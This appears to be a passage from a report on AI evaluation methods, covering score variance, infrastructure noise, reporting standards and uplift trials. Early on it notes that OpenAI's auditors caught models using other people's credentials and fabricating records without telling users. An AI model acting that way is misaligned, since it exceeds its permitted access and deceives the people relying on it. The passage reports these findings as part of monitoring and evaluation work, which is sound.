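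METR's later study inside Anthropic used very different evidence, including benchmark scores for internal models, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the study's main conclusion that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

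Both conclusions can be true. If AI caused 60% of a doubling, AI alone would have increased the pace by a factor of only 1.6. Still, METR employee Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold, and Mowshowitz wrote that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. So access to the company's records seems to have changed the evaluators' view more than testing the model had.

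METR found the surveys and interviews hard to interpret, and its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Cheating and contamination can also distort the benchmark scores that showed a 1.9-fold acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the remaining evidence because Anthropic redacted it.

Developers can use records of real use to check how a model behaves. When OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol redo real coding tasks from its employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400, according to Transformer. OpenAI also monitors its agents at work and gives AI "auditors" large amounts of computing power to provoke misbehaviour by changing the task after each attempt. These auditors have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. Monitoring covers only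 what OpenAI's staff do and what the monitors can detect. Auditors can show that a model is capable of a kind of misbehaviour, but their findings give little idea of how often it will occur.

By late 2026, evaluators of the strongest models were combining several kinds of evidence because they no longer trusted any single score. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest capability results with robustness checks and a separate appendix of diagnostics for the time horizon. In the preceding weeks, METR had also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, which meant judging the company's arguments and evidence. Anthropic had widened its alignment tests for Opus 5.5 to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. It acknowledged in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the testing still has limits.

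## Repeating an evaluation and getting the same answer

Even a carefully checked score comes from one attempt to measure a model, and a second attempt may give a different number. What could cause the difference depends on who repeated the test and when:

| Repetition | What should stay the same | What can still change the score |
|---|---|---|
| The same team reruns its test | Model, tasks, software and settings | Chance, and the state of the computers |
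| Another team runs the test | Model and tasks | Also software, hardware, and settings that the first team didn't write down |
| Someone reruns the test months later | The names of the model and the test | Also the model behind the name, the tasks, and the way the evaluator calculates the result |

### Rerunning the same test

A language model normally picks each token at random from the probable ones, and one different word early in a run can lead an agent to a different plan.

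In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary when an evaluation is repeated. They ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, harness and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten scores for each combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored anywhere from 21.4% to 26.4% in one harness. If researchers run each model only once, an improvement of two or three points may be due to chance.

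The scores also don't show how unreliable an agent is on individual tasks. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on average in a single attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% every time. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, these figures would be about 88% and 0.5%. The tasks must therefore differ a lot in difficulty, which matters when an evaluator calculates error bars.

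Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs than an overall score does. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use business software, describes a task on which the same agent's score ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the software started each run in an identical state. The researchers picked this task as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such large differences occur. Some tests vary very little. For example, when *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same job, the success rate was close to 96% each time.

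### Why temperature 0 doesn't solve the problem

An evaluator can set the temperature to 0, which makes the model always take the most probable token. The scores Bjarnason and colleagues measured varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings, although in theory every run at temperature 0 should be identical.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explained why. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a calculation can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Batch size varies with the number of other users, so the model's probabilities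 shift very slightly from one request to the next. This rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny shift can change which one is more probable.

The company asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the staff rewrote the calculations so that the batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same.

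This fix slows the server down. In a small speed test, the same requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in another open-source server, so evaluators who run open models on their own machines can now choose repeatable answers. Evaluators who test closed models through an API mostly don't have that option. According to *GYROval* (2026), hosted services currently don't guarantee identical answers, and *M-GATE* (2026) notes that some reasoning models don't accept temperature 0.

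Papers differ on how much the servers' variation affects scores. *M-GATE* reports that repeated runs with fixed settings can move accuracy by a few points, while *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives double-digit percentages. Both cite experiments by Atil and colleagues, so the larger figure may describe the worst cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the variation was greatest in reasoning models, because a small early difference can grow over a long chain of thought. It also found that changing the number or type of processors can change the answers.

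This variation makes individual scores less certain, but it probably doesn't favour particular models. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has little effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, and a significant effect on those with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect was about the same size for different models, so a gap between two models' scores more likely has another cause.

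Temperature 0 may also be the wrong choice even when it makes a model's answers repeatable. *GYROval* cites a warning from Evan Miller of Anthropic, whose 2024 paper on error bars many evaluators follow. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At normal temperature, an evaluator can estimate these chances by repeating each question. At temperature 0, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above 50% and always gets it wrong otherwise. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and reruns can't reduce it because they all give the same answers. The average can shift too, in one example from 67% to 75%. An evaluator who wants to know how a model behaves in ordinary use therefore learns more from several runs at normal temperature.

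### How many tasks and how many runs

Two kinds of variation make a score uncertain. The between-task variance measures how much a model's chance of success differs from task to task, and it matters because another set of tasks would have been a little easier or harder. The within-task variance measures how much the result changes when the model repeats the same task. For n tasks run k times each, the variance of the mean score is:

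(between-task variance + within-task variance / k) / n

The standard error is the square root of the measured score's variance, and the true score lies within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. Running each task more times reduces only the within-task part of the variance, while adding tasks reduces both the within-task and between-task parts.

For a pass-or-fail test, the two variances add up to the score multiplied by one minus the score. At a score of 60%, this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If both variances are 0.12, the results are:

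| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.8 |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.5 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 |

If the variance within tasks equals the variance between tasks, doubling the number of tasks makes the score as precise as rerunning the original 100 without limit. This equal split is realistic, at least for coding agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview's score in one harness had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks, which implies a within-task variance of about 0.11, or half of the total.

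When a team reruns the same 100 tasks, the between-task variance doesn't affect how much the scores differ, because the tasks haven't changed. The scores of single runs vary with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, although the standard error is 4.9. A team that gets nearly the same score several times may therefore be too confident about how well the model would do on other tasks of the same kind.

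The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, and a model that understands one project's code may do well on many of its tasks. The test therefore provides less information than 500 independent tasks would, and the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

### Is a six-point gap real?

Suppose one model scores 60% and another 66% on the same 100 tasks, with five runs per task. The simplest comparison treats the two scores as independent. Each score has a standard error of 3.8 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5 to 16.5 points. The second model may be much better or slightly worse. Even with unlimited runs per task, the interval would include zero.

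The tasks that one model finds hard are usually hard for the other too, and a paired comparison takes advantage of this. The evaluator calculates the difference between the models on each task, then divides the standard deviation of these differences by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. The table assumes that the two models' chances of success have a correlation of 0.8 across tasks, and keeps both variances at 0.12:

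| Runs per task | Interval, comparing only the overall scores | Interval, comparing task by task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.6 to 19.6 points | −4.5 to 16.5 points |
| 5 | −4.5 to 16.5 points | −0.1 to 12.1 points |
| 10 | −4.1 to 16.1 points | 0.7 to 11.3 points |

With ten runs and a paired comparison, the evaluator can just barely conclude that the second model is better. Extra runs help much more in a paired comparison because pairing has already removed most of the effect of differences in task difficulty, leaving mostly within-task noise. Someone who has only two published scores can't make a paired comparison, because it requires both models' results on every task. They would need a test of more than 500 tasks, run once, to tell a six-point gap from chance.

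To decide how many runs are enough, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random questions ten times and estimate the variance within and between questions. Following Miller, they then look for the number of runs at which the within-question variance, divided by that number, is much smaller than the between-question variance. In their example, the within-question variance is 0.12. Dividing it by ten runs gives 0.012, a tenth of the between-question variance, so further runs would waste money. They also warn against ranking many models by their averages alone, because that treats every small gap as real.

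Small tests also tend to exaggerate the differences they detect. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) traces this problem through decades of research on language software. In the unpaired comparison with five runs, a gap has to exceed about 10.5 points to be statistically significant. If the true gap is three points, any significant result in the right direction is at least 3.5 times the true size. Teams that publish only their significant results will report many gaps that shrink when somebody repeats the test.

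### Memory, processors and time limits

Error bars describe only chance variation, so they don't account for failures such as a computer running out of memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work on a command line, didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of machine errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

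Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but stopped any run that went above it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let runs exceed it temporarily. To find out how much this mattered, Anthropic staff ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit.

Raising the memory limit to three times the recommendation cut the rate of machine errors from 5.8% to 2.1%, but scores hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that point scores rose, because the extra memory helped the model solve tasks it couldn't solve before. With no limit, it scored six points higher than under strict enforcement. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard software packages, and under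 a tight limit the machine runs out of memory before they have written any of their own code. A model that writes the mathematics from scratch can still pass under that limit.

Tight memory limits favor economical solutions, while generous limits favor heavy use of tools. Either is reasonable to test, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects if it is reported without the limit. The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, providing five times as much raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic tested several of its own models and found that the effect went in the same direction each time, but it hadn't rigorously tested other companies' models.

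Time limits can have a similar effect, since a slow server leaves the agent with fewer steps before the deadline. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the API slows down under heavy use, but it didn't measure this. A developer can reserve machines for its evaluations, but an outside evaluator usually has to share the API and can only spread its runs over several days and hope the effects average out.

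Anthropic advises benchmark designers to specify a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit at which the system stops the run. Until evaluators do this consistently, Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to choose time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and they report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

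### When another team runs the test

When two organisations test the same model on the same benchmark, any undocumented choice can make their scores differ. *Evaluation Cards* collected results for 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark, but only 1.8% had results from more than one party. The researchers could compare scores from different organisations in 181 cases, and in 94 (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold.

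Some of these differences are probably chance, since the threshold is the same for tests of any size. With 100 tasks, one run each and the variances used above, two runs by the same team would differ by more than five points nearly a third of the time. Other differences are much too large to be chance. Three organisations' reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. The researchers attribute this range to differences in setup.

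A few of the comparisons may be between different models. In one example from the paper, Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a harder version of MMLU, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. The researchers acknowledge that their method of matching names can also make mistakes with benchmarks. Resolving such cases requires the exact model name and settings, which reports often omit.

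Government institutes have deliberately looked for these problems through the international network's joint testing exercises, in which several institutes run the same tests and compare what they did. In the first, in November 2024, institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They reported that minor differences in method and in model optimisation could affect the results. A second exercise followed in February 2025. *Improving methodologies for agentic evaluations across domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants concentrated more on problems with the testing methods than on how well the models did. This was sensible, because institutes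 can't tell whether they disagree about a model until they know how their methods differ.

Agreement between teams doesn't prove that a score is right. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard's review notes that software bugs can remain when a second team reproduces the result. If two teams had both used the version of LM Eval with the summarisation bug, they would have agreed that a small model was nearly perfect.

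### When the model changes behind its name

Even with careful notes, an evaluator may be unable to repeat an evaluation exactly, because a company can change a model without changing its name. *Evaluation Cards* found results for one model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". The second name identifies a particular version, while the other two may refer to whatever the company was offering that day. Even a fixed version may run on different machines or software over time. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, OpenAI warns that identical requests can give slightly different outputs over time. OpenAI offers a "seed", a number that makes the random choices more repeatable, and a "system fingerprint", a code that helps users notice changes on its side. An evaluator who sees a new fingerprint knows that something has changed, but not whether the change affects scores.

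An evaluator can check for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of tasks. Suppose a model scores 60% on 100 tasks in June and 52% in September. With one run each time and a within-task variance of 0.12, chance alone would produce a change this large about 10% of the time. With five runs each time, it would do so less than 0.1% of the time. Repeated runs are very effective here because the question is whether the model has changed, and the tasks are the same on both dates. However, the evaluator must have run the tasks several times in June, before there was any reason to suspect a change.

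### METR's changes to its own measure

METR's time horizons show how much a result can change when the evaluator improves the test. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the original set of tasks. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and METR modified or removed others that had confusing descriptions or scoring errors, or that models could easily cheat on. It also switched from Vivaria, its own software, to Inspect. The estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 5 hours 20 minutes.

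The model itself hadn't changed. The 31-minute difference is also small compared with the uncertainty METR reported from the beginning. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's original statement that it had too few long tasks to set a firm upper limit but would be surprised by a true value above 20 hours. Because the tasks and the software changed together, the two estimates alone don't show which change caused the difference.

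In March 2026 METR corrected the way it fits its curves, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If the full 20% applied to Opus 4.5, its estimate would fall from 320 minutes to 256, below the original figure. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, between the two revisions. AIgazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record* gave its time horizon as about 14.5 hours, with an interval of six to 98 hours. Later figures put it at about 12 hours, with an interval of five to 66. Comparing a newer model's corrected estimate with the original 14.5 hours would understate the progress between the two models.

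Time horizons are especially sensitive to such changes because a small difference in success rate can change the time horizon a lot. Opus 4.5's original 80% time horizon was only 27 minutes, while its 50% time horizon was nearly five hours, so its chance of success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. On the simple curve from the first section, these figures put b at about 0.6. If the model's success rate on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes were 53% instead of 50%, its 50% time horizon would be about 5 hours 55 minutes. Noise of three percentage points is common even in large tests, and here it would move the 50% time horizon by more than an hour.

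METR re-estimated its results for 14 models with the new tasks and software. It keeps the original and current results on one page, so others can follow the revisions, and publishes its analysis code and raw data, so they can check the calculation. Outsiders can't repeat the whole evaluation, because most of the tasks are private.

### What a report has to state

*Evaluation Cards* reports interviews, held between February and April 2026, with people who run evaluations or use the results. The paper gives the number of interviews as ten in some places and 12 in others, and its list of participants has 12 entries, from companies, government bodies and nonprofits. Nearly all the technical evaluators and most of the policy interviewees raised reproducing results as a problem. Every policy interviewee wanted to know who had produced a score, and people in both groups found it hard to compare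 scores from different setups. The policy interviewees had little time to piece together technical details, so they needed a plain statement of what a result means and how far to trust it.

The researchers turned these needs into a short list of facts that anyone must have to rerun a test. For a question-and-answer test, the minimum is the temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may write. For an agent, a report must also give the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on each run.

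Of the 50,461 results the researchers checked, 96.5% lacked at least one of these facts. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. No agent result included the plan or the limits. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, the researchers had results from both the developer and an outsider. The developers' results included none of the basic settings, and the outsiders' included an average of 16.6%. Some of these gaps may exist because the researchers took some of their data from leaderboards, which may leave out details given in the original reports, but readers who rely on those leaderboards don't see the details either.

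Reporting everything on the minimum list still wouldn't be enough to repeat an evaluation, because the list leaves out hardware, which changed Anthropic's scores by up to six points, and the steps that turn answers into a score. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a summary sheet for the open model Qwen3-4B-Base from published information, but they could name the scoring measure for only five of its 11 capability results.

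Taken together, these findings and OpenAI's advice to outside evaluators suggest that a report should state:

- the exact version of the model, the company that ran it, the dates of the test, the reasoning setting and the active safeguards
- the version of the benchmark, and any tasks that the evaluator changed or left out
- the prompts, tools and harness
- the temperature, and the limits on tokens, attempts, time, memory and processing power
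- the number of runs per task, the error bars, and whether a comparison between models was paired
- the way the evaluator scored crashes, refusals and cheating, and how many of each there were

If evaluators publish the result of every attempt at every task, not just the average, other people can make paired comparisons and recalculate the score under different rules. Evaluators can keep the tasks private by identifying them only by number.

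Most of these details are already in the software's logs, so the main obstacle is publishing them. Earlier proposals asked evaluators to fill in forms, and few did. *Evaluation Cards* instead collects the details automatically from the records of programs such as Inspect and LM Eval, and displays a warning where something is missing. One interviewee said it was "huge" how much time this saved. Much of the tool's content still depends on what evaluators choose to publish, and developers have no obligation to add settings they have left out.

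## Tests that need human participants

Anyone with the software and a budget can rerun an automated test on a new model. A test of how much AI helps people needs new participants each time it is repeated, because the previous ones have already practised the task.

### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign participants to attempt a task with or without AI. The group without AI usually has only the internet. If participants chose their own group, the more motivated ones might pick AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether AI or motivation had helped. With random assignment, the groups differ only by chance, apart from their access to AI.

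Suppose 45 of 100 people succeed with AI and 30 of 100 succeed without it. The uplift can be expressed as 15 percentage points or as a success rate 1.5 times as high. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 28 points, so even 200 participants give only a rough estimate.

Evaluators accept the expense of human participants because a model's own score doesn't show how well a person can do with its help. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them.

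### What 16 practitioners reported

Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies, out of 53 they approached, in July and August 2025. Their study, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), was led by the American think tank RAND. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial, the formal name for this design.) Fourteen of the interviewees worked at American institutions. Only one worked at an AI company, probably because companies restrict what their staff can disclose.

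The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them about biology. The interviewees didn't expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons. The number of participants ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If the invented example had that median number, with 55 people in each group, the interval would run from about −3 to 33 points, so the researchers couldn't rule out that AI had made no difference.

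Paskov and colleagues identified nine difficulties and rated how well ordinary trial methods handle each. They describe the ratings as a guide to interpretation, not an objective classification.

| Phase | Difficulty | Are ordinary trial methods enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Choosing tasks that resemble the real activity | Largely |
| Design | Deciding what the comparison group may use | No |
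| Recruitment | Finding the right kind of participant | Largely |
| Recruitment | Allowing for different and growing skill with AI | No |
| Execution | Keeping the AI system the same throughout | No, and other fields offer little precedent |
| Execution | Keeping AI help away from the comparison group | No |
| Execution | Allowing for participants' expectations of AI | No |
| Documentation | Describing the study without revealing secrets | Largely |
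| Documentation | Applying the result to later models and years | Largely |

When designing a study, researchers have to simplify the real activity to make it testable. One interviewee worried that the simulated networks in a cybersecurity study weren't realistic enough for the measured uplift to matter. Another pointed out that a misuse study usually covers one route to a harmful goal, so finding no uplift on that route doesn't rule out uplift on others.

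The choice of comparison group can change how much an AI system appears to help. Suppose programmers complete 50% of tasks with an AI assistant, 45% with an older autocomplete tool and 30% with a plain text editor. The assistant's uplift, or improvement over the comparison group, is 5 percentage points against the autocomplete tool and 20 against the text editor. Some studies allow the comparison group only basic internet search, while others give it access to human experts or different software.

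Participants' expectations can affect the result. Drug researchers can give the comparison group a dummy pill so that participants don't know which group they are in, but people in an AI study know whether they are talking to a chatbot. Someone who expects AI to help may try harder or trust a wrong answer. Researchers can still keep the people who score the work from knowing which group it came from.

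Secrecy makes published results hard to interpret, since developers' reports often leave out basic facts about the method. "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" one interviewee asked. Comparisons over time are difficult too. If participants' success rate rises from 10% to 15%, 22% and 33% over three years, and each year's study compares the new AI with the previous year's, each study will show an uplift of about 1.5 times, even though people have become more than three times as successful since the start.

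### A trial in a real laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of AI's effect on novices in a physical biology laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Earlier laboratory studies were very small. For example, the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had too few participants for a statistically significant result, although the researchers learned a lot from watching people work.

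The Active Site trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. Active Site gave 77 of them access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet only. The developers' safety classifiers were off.

Participants attempted five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that doesn't cause disease. They got goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. Before the trial, the researchers registered their main measure, which was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

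Only four people in the AI group completed all three (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Both rates were far below what anyone had expected:

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption from pilot simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by subject experts and people with strong forecasting records | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

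With so few successes, two more in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

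Partial results favoured the AI group. Its members were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked in four of the tasks. They also succeeded at growing cells more often (68.8% against 55.3%) and about six days sooner. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead in success rate that large about 6% of the time.

The researchers combined the five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate deserves less weight than a planned one because they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They had also lowered the success threshold for virus production after the trial ended, though before they knew who was in which group.

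The trial is evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It also makes a very large average uplift unlikely, at least on tasks like these. The interval includes both no effect and a substantial one, so the trial doesn't show that AI gave no help. It also doesn't show how AI would affect a whole project, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

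Zhang and colleagues probably found a larger uplift than this trial partly because their participants answered questions and solved problems on a computer instead of handling cells. But hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior researchers, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

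*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a later analysis of the participants' conversations by RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. The analysis found that the mid-2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice, while models from 2026 were more accurate. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, but only another trial could show whether novices would use the better advice successfully.

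The models were already old when the results came out. The trial ended on 22 August 2025 and the paper appeared on 18 February 2026. By then Claude Opus 4, one of the main models at the start, was nine months old. Claude Opus 4.6 was released the same month as the paper. METR estimates, mostly from software tasks, that its time horizon was about five times as long as that of GPT-5, which was added late in the trial.

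Medical research is usually much further behind the newest models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) found that the median randomised trial was published 21 months after the release of the model it tested. Half of the trials that named a model didn't specify the version. The researchers attribute most of the delay to the choice of model, because 62% of the trials tested a family that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study, but there were only 22 such trials. Active Site avoided much of this delay by starting with the newest models, but those models still aged during the trial and the analysis.

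### When the model changes during the study

Companies can update a model without telling its users, and Paskov and colleagues consider this the difficulty most specific to language models. It also affects automated tests, but an update is more likely during a study that lasts months. One interviewee noticed the same model refusing more requests than before, and said that researchers who miss such a change are "comparing apples and oranges".

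If an AI tool is updated during a study and everyone in the AI group gets the update on the same day, the comparison with the other group is still fair, but the study measures the effect of a changing set of tools instead of one model. If some participants get the update earlier than others, people in the same group have received different treatments, and the researchers may not know who received which.

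Active Site deliberately added GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants had Opus 4.1 for only the last five sessions. This is realistic, because a real user would also switch to a better model, but the trial can't show how much either model helped by itself. Zhang and colleagues also added Claude Opus 4 about halfway through their study. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

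### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

It is usually harder to keep a comparison group away from AI than from a trial drug, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Suppose AI raises success from 20% to 40%, and a quarter of the comparison group secretly uses it with the same benefit. That group's success rate rises to 25%, so the measured uplift is 15 percentage points instead of 20. Participants who are given AI can also pass on its advice to the comparison group, especially if they share a classroom or office.

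Active Site gave participants its own laptops and phones, blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and kept the groups in separate rooms. In the exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group still admitted using AI occasionally. Leaving them out didn't change the conclusions, though others may have used AI without admitting it. Zhang and colleagues recorded AI use on their own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. Most of the people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, so they had little reason to cheat. A bonus would have brought their motivation closer to an attacker's, but would also have made cheating more tempting.

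METR had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In its first productivity study, which used data from early 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that a second study, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, gave an unreliable answer. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

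Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four out of the study, the study will find no saving.

METR estimated that AI cut working time by 18% for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. It had also reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some developers from taking part.

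### When the people of interest can't take part

Researchers who study how criminals could misuse AI can't recruit criminals, so they test students or professionals, whose motives and limits are different. Active Site's participants had to follow safety rules, stop after four hours and do no homework, while a real attacker could work all night or ask an accomplice for help. But an attacker would also have to find a laboratory and buy materials, so it isn't clear whether using student volunteers makes the danger look larger or smaller.

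Paskov and colleagues rate recruitment among the problems that ordinary methods can largely handle. That seems optimistic for misuse studies, because decisions about dangerous capabilities often depend on a few rare people rather than on the average. Suppose AI would enable only one novice in 100 to do something dangerous. A group of 77 novices would include no such person about 46% of the time, and if it did include one, the group's average would hardly change.

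Even when researchers can lawfully recruit experts, they may not be able to afford them. One interviewee who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much.

### When participants get better at using AI

Uplift depends on how well people use the tool, and many are still learning. The interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to gain little, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Another interviewee said that people often confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do with the same model in a few years. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how users would do in a few years, but a trial measures their current performance.

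Active Site gave all participants four hours of AI training before assigning them to the AI group or the internet group. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more weren't more successful at growing cells, so extra practice without better advice may not have helped. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

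### Remedies and their costs

The interviewees proposed nine remedies. Each has a drawback:

| Remedy | What it would improve | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared libraries of tasks | Realism and comparison between studies | Organisations have to agree on the tasks and pay for them together |
| Standard comparison groups | Interpretation of the uplift | The standard goes out of date as AI spreads into ordinary tools |
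| Testing or teaching AI skills first | Balance between the groups | It takes time, and trained participants are less like ordinary users |
| Fixed model versions | Consistency during the study | The developer has to cooperate, and users outside the study move on to newer models |
| Blocking, monitoring and separating groups | Protection against hidden AI use | It requires equipment and staff, and makes the setting less natural |
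| Studying products that companies release in stages | Access to real users | It depends on companies' plans and can't cover most dangerous tasks |
| AI agents as stand-ins in pilot studies | Cheap detection of faulty tasks | Agents may not behave like people |
| Further analysis after the study | Adjustment for dropouts and rule-breaking | It can't rescue a badly designed study |
| Expert advisory boards and restricted reports | Safe sharing of sensitive details | The public sees less of the evidence |

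METR is also considering other designs. Shorter studies with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI, but they cost more per hour. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though the tasks might be less like their normal work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing, but then even more developers might refuse to join, and METR would need more participants for the same precision.

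*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines that cover many of these ideas. They include measuring participants' AI skill before assigning groups, tracking who actually used AI, and fixing the model version. For a new claim about AI's effects, the paper recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005, compared with the common threshold of 0.05 that Hong and colleagues used. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one.

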